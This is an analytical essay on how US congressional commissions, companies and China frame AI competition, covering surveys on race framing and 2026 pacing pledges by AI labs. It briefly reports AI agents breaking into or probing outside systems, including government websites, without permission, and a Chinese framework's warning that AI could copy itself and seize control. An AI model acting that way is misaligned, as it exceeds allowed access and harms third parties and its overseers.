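Congress created two commissions on China in October 2000. The law that gave China permanent normal trade relations, which President Bill Clinton signed on 10 October, established the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). The USCC followed twenty days later. Opponents of the trade deal had worried about American security and about human rights in China, and Congress created a commission for each concern. If descriptions of Chinese AI depended only on the facts, the two commissions should by now describe it in much the same way.

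The commissions described AI differently, possibly because Congress asked them different questions. Five other bodies help test that explanation. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) as temporary commissions, each to study one technology. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is the NSCAI's private successor. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) and the French parliament's technology assessment office (OPECST) advise legislators, but their mandates don't concern a rival country.

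| Body | Subject | Lifespan | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCC | Effect of ties with China on American security | Permanent, since 2000 | 12 people whom party leaders in Congress choose |
| CECC | Human rights and the rule of law in China | Permanent, since 2000 | Seats for 9 senators, 9 representatives and 5 officials |
| NSCAI | AI in national security and defense | 2018 to 2021 | 15 technologists, executives, academics and former officials |
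| SCSP | American competitiveness in AI and other technologies | Private, since 2021 | Founder, board and staff, many from the NSCAI |
| NSCEB | Biotechnology and national security | Temporary, since 2022 | Legislators and outside experts |
| MedPAC | What Medicare pays for care | Permanent, since 1997 | 17 outside experts |
| OPECST | Consequences of scientific and technological choices | Permanent, since 1983 | 18 deputies and 18 senators |

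### AI as an instrument of repression

The CECC writes about AI mainly as something Chinese officials use on people. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes local authorities who use AI analytics to single people out for vague behavioral signs and intervene before anything has happened. It also reports that Beijing requires large language models to follow the Communist Party's policies and propaganda, and that it exports censorship technology to other authoritarian governments. It cites DeepSeek as an example of how the state can build censorship and surveillance into a start-up's product. An earlier annual report, quoted in The Sociable's *Congressional report rips China a new one on Orwellian use of technology*, had already described an "Orwellian policing platform" that watched Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

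The dangers the CECC describes come from AI that works as its owners intend. The USCC's commissioners mostly fear that Chinese AI will overtake American AI or get inside American infrastructure. The people the CECC worries about live mostly in China, and a better American model would not help them, so its remedies differ too. The priorities in the CECC's *Chairs Release 2025 Annual Report* (2025) are forced labor, detained Americans, organ harvesting and harassment of exiles, and none of the recommendations calls for building AI faster. The technology measures include a task force to disrupt exports of surveillance tools and a list of Chinese police bodies that the Commerce Department could bar from buying American biometric equipment.

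The USCC and the CECC described what seems to be the same body of Chinese rules differently, each according to its mandate. In 2024 the USCC's commissioners counted China's rules on testing chatbots for "safe" answers as a handicap for Chinese companies. The CECC called the rules "data evaluation standards" and covered them under censorship. Both descriptions are accurate, because the tests delay developers by weeks and result in chatbots that won't discuss Tiananmen.

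In a report on Chinese censorship prepared for the USCC, the research firm Exovera (2024) found that many of the Party's AI censorship tools rely on American processors and cloud computing. That would have been another reason to control chip exports, but the Commission defended its chip proposals on military and intelligence grounds. None of its nine AI recommendations since 2024 mentions the censorship or surveillance of people in China.

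The CECC is no friendlier to Beijing than the USCC. Its co-chair, Representative Chris Smith, called China a "systemic rival" that wants to impose its tyranny on the rest of the world. But the CECC makes little use of race framing. The two commissions agree about Chinese products inside the United States. The CECC's chairs back measures to keep high-risk AI models off government and critical-infrastructure networks, and the USCC and the House chairmen proposed similar measures a year later.

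A House document from the month before suggests that not every report on human rights would describe AI as the CECC did. *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025) came from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on China, which exists to study competition with the Communist Party. It also described predictive policing, but went on to discuss China's investment in AGI, which it called potentially transformative. The CECC's December summary of its findings does not mention AGI.

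Most members of the CECC can introduce bills, which gives it a way to get its advice adopted that the USCC lacks. Its leaders sponsored what became the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, and the 2025 release lists six more bills that the chairs support, none of them about AI. The commission's link to the executive branch has weakened. Five officials from the State, Commerce and Labor departments sat on it in 2024, according to CECC (2024), but a year later all five seats were empty.

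### The AI commission and "justified confidence"

The NSCAI's language about China was much closer to the USCC's. Its fifteen commissioners presented their *Final Report* (March 2021) as "a strategy for winning the AI era", and the Washington Times (2021) quoted their statement that "we must win the AI competition". But they wrote in the executive summary that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough. This was also an argument against the Manhattan Project for AI that the USCC proposed three years later, since a Manhattan Project needs one definable goal.

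The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, according to HSToday. That implies $2 billion in 2022 and $62 billion over the five years. The commission also called for a National Technology Foundation, three times as many national AI research institutes, and a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Peterson (2021) noted that the sums went well beyond the targets in an AI law that Congress had just passed. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* describes the commissioners' figure of $40 billion as a "modest down payment", with hundreds of billions to follow.

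The NSCAI stands out for devoting a whole chapter to whether AI systems would work. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argued that nobody in government would adopt, use or pay for systems that routinely failed or behaved unpredictably, and that the public would not support them either. This is the view of safety as a competitive asset, but with the government as the customer. A lead in AI research does not help an army that cannot trust its software enough to use it.

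The commissioners described current systems as brittle near the limits of their abilities and vulnerable to attack. They thought the Pentagon's methods for testing ordinary software could not give enough assurance, so "an entirely new type" of testing would be needed, with continuous checks while a system runs. They wanted a full-time official for responsible AI in every department critical to national security, reviews of the riskiest systems, a way for staff to report irresponsible development, and a way for people affected by an AI system's actions to appeal. They took their central term from an engineering standard that requires stronger grounds for confidence as people depend more on a system. They left the officials in charge to decide how much confidence is enough.

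The argument from adoption works only for failures that users notice. If an image classifier mistakes buses for tanks, its operators will notice within a week and stop using it. But they will have no reason to stop using a system that works well for three years and then fails once, badly, until it is too late. The demand for confidence would keep out the classifier but not the second system, so the commissioners also needed tests and reviews that do not depend on what operators notice.

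The chapter is also about the government's own systems, so it would not have required companies to test chatbots before selling them to the public. But it does propose testing American AI for reasons unrelated to Chinese sabotage, which the USCC's AI recommendations do not.

In another chapter, the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024, three days before the USCC published its call for an AGI program, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over that decision. Nobody has shown that the NSCAI's proposal led to the agreement, but the proposal suggests that people who believe in a race can still support a rule that binds both sides.

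The NSCAI and the USCC both treated AI as a race, but the NSCAI wrote far more about testing because of its mandate and its members. The law that created it lists competitiveness and technological advantage among its subjects, along with the risks of military use and ethical concerns. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. Other members came from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Jason Matheny had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm. They knew how AI systems fail, while nothing in the USCC members' biographies suggests similar knowledge. Several NSCAI members also worked for companies that stood to gain from more federal spending on cloud computing, which created a potential conflict of interest.

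The commissioners also saw trust as a way to distinguish the United States from China. Schmidt told a congressional hearing that the country must offer a "democratic model" in the face of "digital authoritarianism", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). The CECC documents the same repression for the sake of its victims, while Schmidt treated it as a reason for American agencies to respect privacy and as a selling point for the American model.

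### Who counts what Congress adopted

Before their final report, the NSCAI's commissioners sent Congress interim recommendations from 2019 on, often with draft legal text, while it was working on the defense bills. In March 2021 they wrote that Congress had "already adopted a number" of them in the defense act for fiscal 2021. They spent their last months trying to get more into the next year's act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Yll Bajraktari, the NSCAI's former executive director, told senators in 2023 that Congress had passed "many" of the commission's legislative recommendations.

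"A number" and "many" come from people assessing their own work, and neither is given with a total. The successor project to another temporary body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, publishes a yearly count. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, judged that policymakers had fully implemented about 35 percent of the commission's 82 recommendations, while another 34 percent were close to implementation and 17 percent were on track. The commission's success rate is therefore about 35 percent if only full implementation counts, or about 86 percent if all three categories do. The share fully implemented had been 48 percent a year earlier. Adopted recommendations can be undone, so the result depends on when the count is made as well as who makes it.

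Congress has never appropriated anything near the $32 billion a year that the NSCAI proposed for non-defense AI research. Bajraktari asked for that amount again in 2023, and in May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed it in a policy roadmap. The National Science Foundation began a pilot version of the shared pool of computing power that the commission proposed in January 2024, but the White House council on technology competition that the commissioners wanted still did not exist four years after they proposed it.

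A recommendation's cost seems to predict whether it is adopted at least as well as its framing does. The commission with technical experts, draft bills and good timing got some of its cheaper recommendations into law, but its expensive ones were mostly just mentioned in speeches. The USCC's record looks similar. Nobody funded the AGI program it recommended, while the change it recommended to parcel duties, which raised revenue, was adopted.

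### What the private successor kept

The NSCAI closed in October 2021, and the government archived its reports online in the CyberCemetery, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) introduced a project led by Schmidt, with Bajraktari as chief executive and the NSCAI's vice chair, Robert Work, on the board. They modeled it on a study group that Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Federal News Network's *Tech panel pushes ‘new public-private model’ for competition with China* reported that many former NSCAI employees were on the project's staff.

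The project kept the NSCAI's themes and extended them from AI to a dozen technologies. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, the testimony in which he repeated the $32 billion request, Bajraktari also kept the argument about trust. He wrote that governments that balance innovation with safe and responsible development "will gain a competitive advantage". He wanted regulators to use their existing powers sector by sector and to focus on the most consequential uses of AI.

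Less of this remains in SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), which the project wrote for the incoming Trump administration to imitate the work that the missing White House council would do. The report grades technologies by which country leads, which way the trend runs and how confident the project is in its judgment (China leads in advanced batteries, with high confidence). The key findings cover infrastructure, commercialization, global standards and dependence on foreign suppliers. They mention red tape as a hindrance but don't mention testing. The format partly explains the omission, because a scorecard of which country leads doesn't rate whether a technology works safely. But a legislator who used this scorecard would not learn that the same people had once treated testing as a condition of winning.

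Going private also changed the rules. The NSCAI held five public plenary sessions and released more than 2,500 pages of material, though it did so after a privacy group won a lawsuit over its disclosure duties. Nobody can force a private foundation's project to deliberate in public. Congress doesn't choose its board either, so its bipartisanship depends on whom Schmidt invites.

### A "ChatGPT moment" for biology

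The NSCEB framed competition as a race even more strongly than the NSCAI had. Senator Todd Young chaired it, and its vice chair, Michelle Rozo, had testified to the USCC in 2024 that Washington lagged in combining AI with biology. In their April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commissioners warned that China was close to dominance and that the United States had about three years to respond. They asked for at least $15 billion over five years.

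The commissioners wanted the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource and give researchers a single way to access it, because AI models that design proteins or predict how a drug will behave need large amounts of clean data. They also predicted that biotechnology would have its own ChatGPT moment, and that if China got there first, the United States would never catch up.

The commissioners' analogy to AI undercuts their argument that being first in biology would create a lead nobody could close. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several competitors had similar products within a year. Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have since come close to the best American ones. OpenAI gained customers and fame from being first, but not an insurmountable lead. Biology may be different, since a factory for cell therapies is harder to copy than a language model, but then the argument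 should rest on that difficulty rather than on the analogy.

The commissioners asked for simpler routes to market for familiar biological products, treating some precautions as needless delay, but they also asked Congress to direct the executive to advance safe, secure and responsible research. Biologists have worked for decades with the idea that an accident in their own laboratory can be as bad as an enemy's attack, and any commission that studies biology has to confront it.

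Their advice on Chinese suppliers matches the BIOSECURE Act, for which Kuiken credited the USCC. Members of Congress introduced the bill in January 2024, before either commission included it in an annual or final report, so at least three groups can claim some of the credit.

### Without a rival in the mandate

MedPAC, another standing advisory commission, is the American body most like the USCC in form. The head of the GAO appoints its members, and it advises on what Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, should pay for. In June 2024, a few months before the USCC called for a crash program, MedPAC's report included a chapter on medical software, including programs that use AI to read scans.

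For the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), the question is how to pay for AI. Medicare usually gives a hospital one sum for a whole stay. If it pays extra each time a program reads a scan, the hospital has a reason to run the program on everybody. If the fixed sum has to cover the software, the hospital has a reason to use it only where it saves money or improves care. MedPAC's staff and commissioners also worried about thin evidence, because the Food and Drug Administration can clear a device for resembling one already on the market, which does not show that patients do better with it. The burden of proof therefore falls on the seller. Here testing is how a buyer avoids paying for something useless or harmful, and the case for it does not depend on competition with China.

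MedPAC's case shows how far a mandate can change the subject, but it reveals little about views of frontier AI, because a program that looks for strokes raises none of the questions about AGI that the USCC took up. OPECST is a closer match. Three of its members, from the far right, the center right and the Socialists, wrote about the same models as the USCC for another legislature. They published their report on generative AI on 28 November 2024, nine days after the USCC's.

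The French legislators wanted a single international organization, the United Nations, to lead the governance of AI, with rules that built on work by the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. They did not propose a race to AGI, but they wanted France or Europe to develop an independent industry, from chips to applications, because they disliked depending on American companies. They treated those companies as rivals, although their mandate had not named any.

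The absence of a race did not make them more worried about accidents either. They wanted the summit that France was about to host to abandon the British summit's exclusive focus on AI's risks in 2023. This should discourage anyone who hopes that legislators would concentrate on safety if they stopped talking about China, because national pride and hopes of growth can push safety aside even without a race.

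### Mandate, members or events

The seven bodies differ in mandate, membership, country and date, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. The best comparison is between the USCC and the CECC, because both advise Congress on China. Their mandates clearly affect which harms the commissioners report and what they want done. The NSCAI's work shows that a mandate can also allow a commission to address safety while describing AI as a race. Both findings concern what a commission covers, and don't show that its members would think differently under another mandate.

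The USCC's mandate also doesn't explain why the commission proposed a crash program for AGI in November 2024. The mandate has listed the same eleven subjects since 2014, and the commission's 2017 and 2019 reports discussed AI without asking for such a program. Between those reports and the proposal, OpenAI released ChatGPT and several new commissioners joined, including two of the three who worked on the proposal. Either could explain the change.

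The framing may come from the commissioners themselves. Party leaders choose commissioners whose views they know, and a senator who thinks AI is a race is unlikely to appoint someone who disagrees. Some people were also involved with more than one of these bodies. Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, founded the SCSP and sat on the NSCEB. Schumer, who led the Senate's work on the NSCAI's proposals, appointed his former aide Kuiken to the USCC. The agreement among the four American bodies that describe AI as a contest is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be. These bodies were also part of a wider discussion. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* compares the SCSP's strategy of May 2024 with Aschenbrenner's essays of June and concludes that mainstream policy discussion had already been moving in a similar direction.

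Legislators who feared China's rise wrote the USCC's statute, and legislators who cared about dissidents wrote the CECC's, so the founders' existing beliefs may have shaped both the mandates and the choice of members.

Senator Tom Cotton's case, however, offers some evidence that commissioners don't simply write down the views they brought with them. Cotton sat on the CECC when it issued its 2024 and 2025 reports, and in May 2025 he introduced the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill. His views might have been expected to influence the CECC's general recommendations that December, but those contain nothing on tracking AI chips. The evidence is weak because Cotton was one of 14 legislators on the commission and busy senators leave much of the drafting to staff. A better test would keep the members and change the mandate. Congress could do this at little expense by adding accidents with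 American AI systems to the USCC's list of subjects and reading what the same twelve commissioners wrote the following year.

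## How China and the AI companies responded

Describing AI development as a race could help start one. If American officials say that China is racing to build AGI and fund their own effort to get there first, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race too. Showing that this happened would require evidence that Chinese leaders changed their plans because of what Americans said, and not because of ChatGPT or the American chip controls. Officials in Beijing clearly know what the Commission writes, but there is much less evidence that it changed what they do.

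### Beijing's view of the Commission

In 2025 China's Foreign Ministry responded to a Commission report by saying that the Commission was ideologically biased and had no credibility, and that the report was itself disinformation, according to Guancha's *时隔多年访问中国后，美反华机构* (2026). Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, calls the Commission an anti-China organization in the headline. Because the ministry rejected the Commission and its report as a whole, its response doesn't show how Beijing viewed the call for an AGI program.

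By July 2026 China's official tone was friendlier. The Chinese embassy in Washington welcomed the Commission's visit to China and hoped it would help the American side see the country objectively. The friendlier tone may have had more to do with Xi Jinping's trip to Washington, due two months later, than with any change of mind about the Commission.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's delegation left on 18 July to meet people "across Government, Business, and Technology" (*U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China*, 2026). Kuiken, the vice chair, said that many American arguments about China rested on assumptions several years out of date. The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and some businesses, and Schriver, the chair, said that hosts who disagreed with the annual report had told them so. The commissioners did not get meetings with the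 leading technology companies, a failure Kuiken called "itself a data point".

Razdan (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that analysts attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. One of them, Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said that China regards the Commission as a participant in policy and not a neutral fact-finder, so letting executives talk candidly to it carries risks for little strategic gain, according to Guancha's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), which relayed his remarks in Chinese. David Zhang of the consultancy Trivium China added that anything a company said might appear in the Commission's annual report as a reason for the next restriction.

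Simon's description is accurate, but it is not much of an accusation, because Congress set up the Commission to recommend policy. The Commission's 2025 recommendations included tighter export controls. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (2026), a cartoon on the state-run site China Economic Net, made the same connection in its caption, which mentioned the failed meetings alongside the 2025 report's call for more controls and sanctions.

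The companies may also have had a more immediate reason to avoid the meeting. The delegation arrived as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of improperly using models from Anthropic, and Kuiken sits on an Anthropic advisory council. A Chinese laboratory's lawyers could have advised against the meeting without guidance from Beijing. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they or the government made the decision.

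Whoever decided on the refusals, they leave the commissioners knowing less about Chinese AI. In 2025, when the commissioners lacked information about China's quantum computing, they presumed that China was hiding its best work. If they do the same for AI, their reports will become more alarming, and Chinese executives will have even less reason to meet them. The framing would then fulfil itself in a modest way, by changing what Americans believe about China without any change in what China does. Frequent contact might interrupt this cycle. Li (2026), in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*, reported that the commissioners want to go back every year.

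### AGI and safety in Chinese policy

China's leaders were using the language of an AI race seven years before the Commission's AGI chapter. The 2017 national AI plan opens by calling for China to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, the same idea that opens the chapter. American documents may have influenced the plan. The analyst Elsa Kania argued at the time that Chinese planners had studied the Obama administration's 2016 reports on AI. So official American writing can probably influence Chinese policy, though those reports were mostly about research and jobs and did not call for a crash program.

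Two ambiguous Chinese terms make the later documents hard to interpret. *Tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual translation of AGI, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. In April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong* AI, only some translators wrote "AGI". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a rule about AI *anquan* may be meant to prevent accidents, leaks or political dissent.

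Despite those ambiguities, China's main documents since the Commission's 2024 report focus more on using AI widely than on reaching AGI first. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which set a target for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government secretly racing to AGI could also publish such a plan, but the targets are consistent with what Luong, the Commission's own analyst, described as a bet on adoption.

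At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and for systems to monitor AI's risks and respond to emergencies. The call for self-reliance is a response to American export controls, not to anything the Commission said about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He said this months before the Commission's report, so the report cannot have been the cause.

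Chinese documents discuss loss of control more openly than the Commission's recommendations do. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI systems might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities. The framework is not binding either, and the rules that Beijing does enforce on chatbots mostly concern political content.

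### Borrowed tools

The policy tools each government has borrowed from the other are better evidence of a reaction. On 10 November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted on its *All Announcements* page that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, and described them as a new tool in technological competition with the United States. China would be adopting an American idea. The Biden administration wrote controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped them that May.

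Chinese companies have won users abroad by letting anyone download their models. If the final text of the rules counts such releases as exports, Beijing would itself cut off the supply of new Chinese open models that worries the House chairmen and the Commission.

The Commission has also borrowed ideas from China. *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Chen, 2026) is a Reuters article about a Commission report on China's data strategy. The commissioners argued that American companies have used up most of the text on the open internet, while China is collecting data that nobody can scrape, from factories and other businesses. Kuiken told Chen that their "number one recommendation" was for Congress to consider a national data strategy and how the government might treat data as an economic asset. Beijing has treated it as one for years. China also makes foreign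 companies keep their Chinese customers' data apart from their global operations, and in November the commissioners proposed stopping brokers from sending Americans' sensitive data to China.

Some of these measures make sense regardless of China, since Americans might want control over their personal data anyway. But once each government defends a measure by pointing to the other's, neither can easily give it up first, so the framing of AI as a race would probably become entrenched in policy.

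### A dialogue with two names

The two governments have also begun formal talks on AI. They held a first dialogue in the United States during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue. *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, said that the next round would be in November and that the governments would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

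The White House called the talks between the two countries the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has renamed the technology. The American name could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the two countries are negotiating over machines smarter than people. Both texts describe the subject as "risks and benefits", which could include nearly anything.

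The incident channel is the more useful part because it addresses a problem that already exists. In September, American companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites. If another such agent got into a Chinese power company, the intrusion would look to the company much like an attack by American intelligence. Quick notice that it was an accident, with enough technical detail for Chinese engineers to check, could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons and kept building missiles, so a channel like this doesn't require either side to stop competing.

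A crisis channel works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Wu (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the September summit also produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Wu found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. The link with trade is a weakness, because the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months and a government angry about tariffs could cancel a round of AI talks in protest.

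Neither government appeared to have published results from the next round by the end of November. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a 23 November discussion of the dialogue's progress.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasted Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that it must develop under human control. Their statements don't fit the idea that Americans worry about safety while China races ahead. Xi had reasons to sound responsible, since China wants a larger say in global AI rules and, being behind in compute, loses little by praising restraint. Still, the agreement to open the channel shows that two governments can compete over AI and cooperate on accidents in the same month. Whether this dialogue is any better than the earlier talks, which the commissioners thought superficial,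 depends on whether the channel is ever used to send a real warning.

### China as an argument for power, data and lighter rules

American AI companies have used competition with China to ask for different things. In November 2024, OpenAI warned of a "compute gap" and offered a blueprint for American infrastructure, including special economic zones where states would approve data centers faster. In March 2025, it told the White House that DeepSeek showed how narrow the American lead had become. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not. In October 2025, it told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States, and asked for 100 new gigawatts a year.

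The power figures are real, and data centers need electricity, but OpenAI attached the China argument to whatever it was short of at the time. On copyright, the argument also obviously served the company's own interests, because authors and newspapers were suing it.

Anthropic also cited competition with China in its March 2025 submission to the White House. It asked for 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, tighter chip controls, and government testing of advanced models. Nvidia opposed tighter chip controls, saying that sales to China would keep the world's developers on American technology. Both companies said they wanted the United States to win, so that goal alone cannot tell a legislator which of them is right. Each company's position also suited its business, because the controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and Nvidia would lose customers.

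Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an example of how the argument can change a person's stated position. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency license the most capable models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz asked him about requiring prior government approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, but the question had also changed from how to prevent harm to how to beat China.

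### Companies that want to slow down

In September 2026 some of the same companies began to argue for restraint, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both it and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not commit their companies to anything similar.

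On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Ten days before the signing, Trump had promised not to hinder the industry's growth, so he evidently saw the accord as compatible with rapid growth.

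Besides signing, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September and announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Giving up a product costs money, so this is better evidence of real worry than an essay would be. But OpenAI also had reasons to look careful even if it believed its models were safe. The pause followed the intrusions into government websites, and on the day of the accord The New York Times described how staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and how executives had put release dates first.

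On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The same day Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

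In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei addressed the concern that China would catch up. He argued that if democracies deny China advanced chips, they gain time to build AI more carefully and still stay ahead. His position is coherent, and it depends on how much a shortage of chips holds back Chinese models, which Luong and the commissioners also dispute. Kimi K2.5 caught up with GPT-5.2 on one index in under two months. If the true gap were that small, a six-week delay would use up most of it. Benchmarks probably understate the gap, though, because American laboratories keep stronger models in-house.

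*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. By that estimate, the pause would do almost nothing for either China or safety. The objection about China applies only to a longer pause.

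Altman and Brockman gave a different kind of answer in their statement, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they mean this, they do not have to show that the United States would stay ahead, because being first to build a system nobody controls is not a victory. The statement is easy to make while superintelligence is still a forecast. To prove it, the company would have to stop at one of its own limits while a rival went past.

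A limit also restrains only the laboratories that accept it. OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure its perplexity without asking the developer, so outsiders could check Moonshot's published models more easily than OpenAI's closed ones. To check a model that a Chinese laboratory kept to itself, they would need the kind of access that the Commission failed to get in July.

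## What surveys and experiments show about race framing

Nobody can tell how much talk of an AI race contributed to Sam Altman's change of position on licensing, because too much else changed between his two Senate hearings. An experiment can isolate the effect of the wording. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference.

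### Four texts about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and published it in 2019 through the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. The polling firm YouGov supplied 2,000 American adults, who all read that an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more.

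A second group also read that American military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead. This "nationalism" text quoted a leaked White House memo about "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project". The Commission later compared its own proposal to the Manhattan Project. A third group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, and that Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth group read about the same dangers, but with a hopeful quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of the world.

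Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

| Text | People | Invest more: agree (disagree) | Cooperate: agree (disagree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race only | 510 | 49% (14%) | 49% (16%) |
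| Nationalism | 505 | 48% (17%) | 46% (19%) |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% (20%) | 50% (16%) |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% (13%) | 51% (15%) |

With groups of this size, a gap of less than about six points can easily be chance. The nationalism text had no measurable effect, and its readers were if anything slightly less supportive of military investment. Only the war-risk text had a clear effect. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe report this as a 27 percent fall in agreement with military investment, which sounds larger than the differences in the table. The figure seems to refer to the average score. If strong agreement counts as 2 and strong disagreement as −2, and people who answered "don't know" get the overall average, the control group scored about 0.61 and the war-risk group about 0.45. That is 27 percent lower, but less than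 a fifth of a point on a scale that spans four points.

The experiment is also a weaker test of race framing than it looks, because the control group had read about an arms race too. Even the statement about investment mentioned falling behind China. Zhang and Dafoe therefore found that adding a patriotic argument had almost no effect on people who had already heard about a race, but they could not measure the effect of hearing about the race itself. They also did not ask about safety rules for companies or check weeks later whether the war-risk text still had an effect.

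According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*, answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people saw no conflict between an AI buildup and cooperation with China. Among readers of the war-risk text the correlation was −0.12, so a few more of them saw a trade-off, but most still didn't.

### When a question brings in a rival

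Two later polls come closer to measuring the effect of that first mention, though neither was a proper experiment. America's New Majority Project, a group linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich, commissioned a survey of 2,000 registered voters in May 2024. Interviewers asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or that "put limits on its development" (America's New Majority Project, 2024). They then asked people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for speed rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while half the voters still wanted limits.

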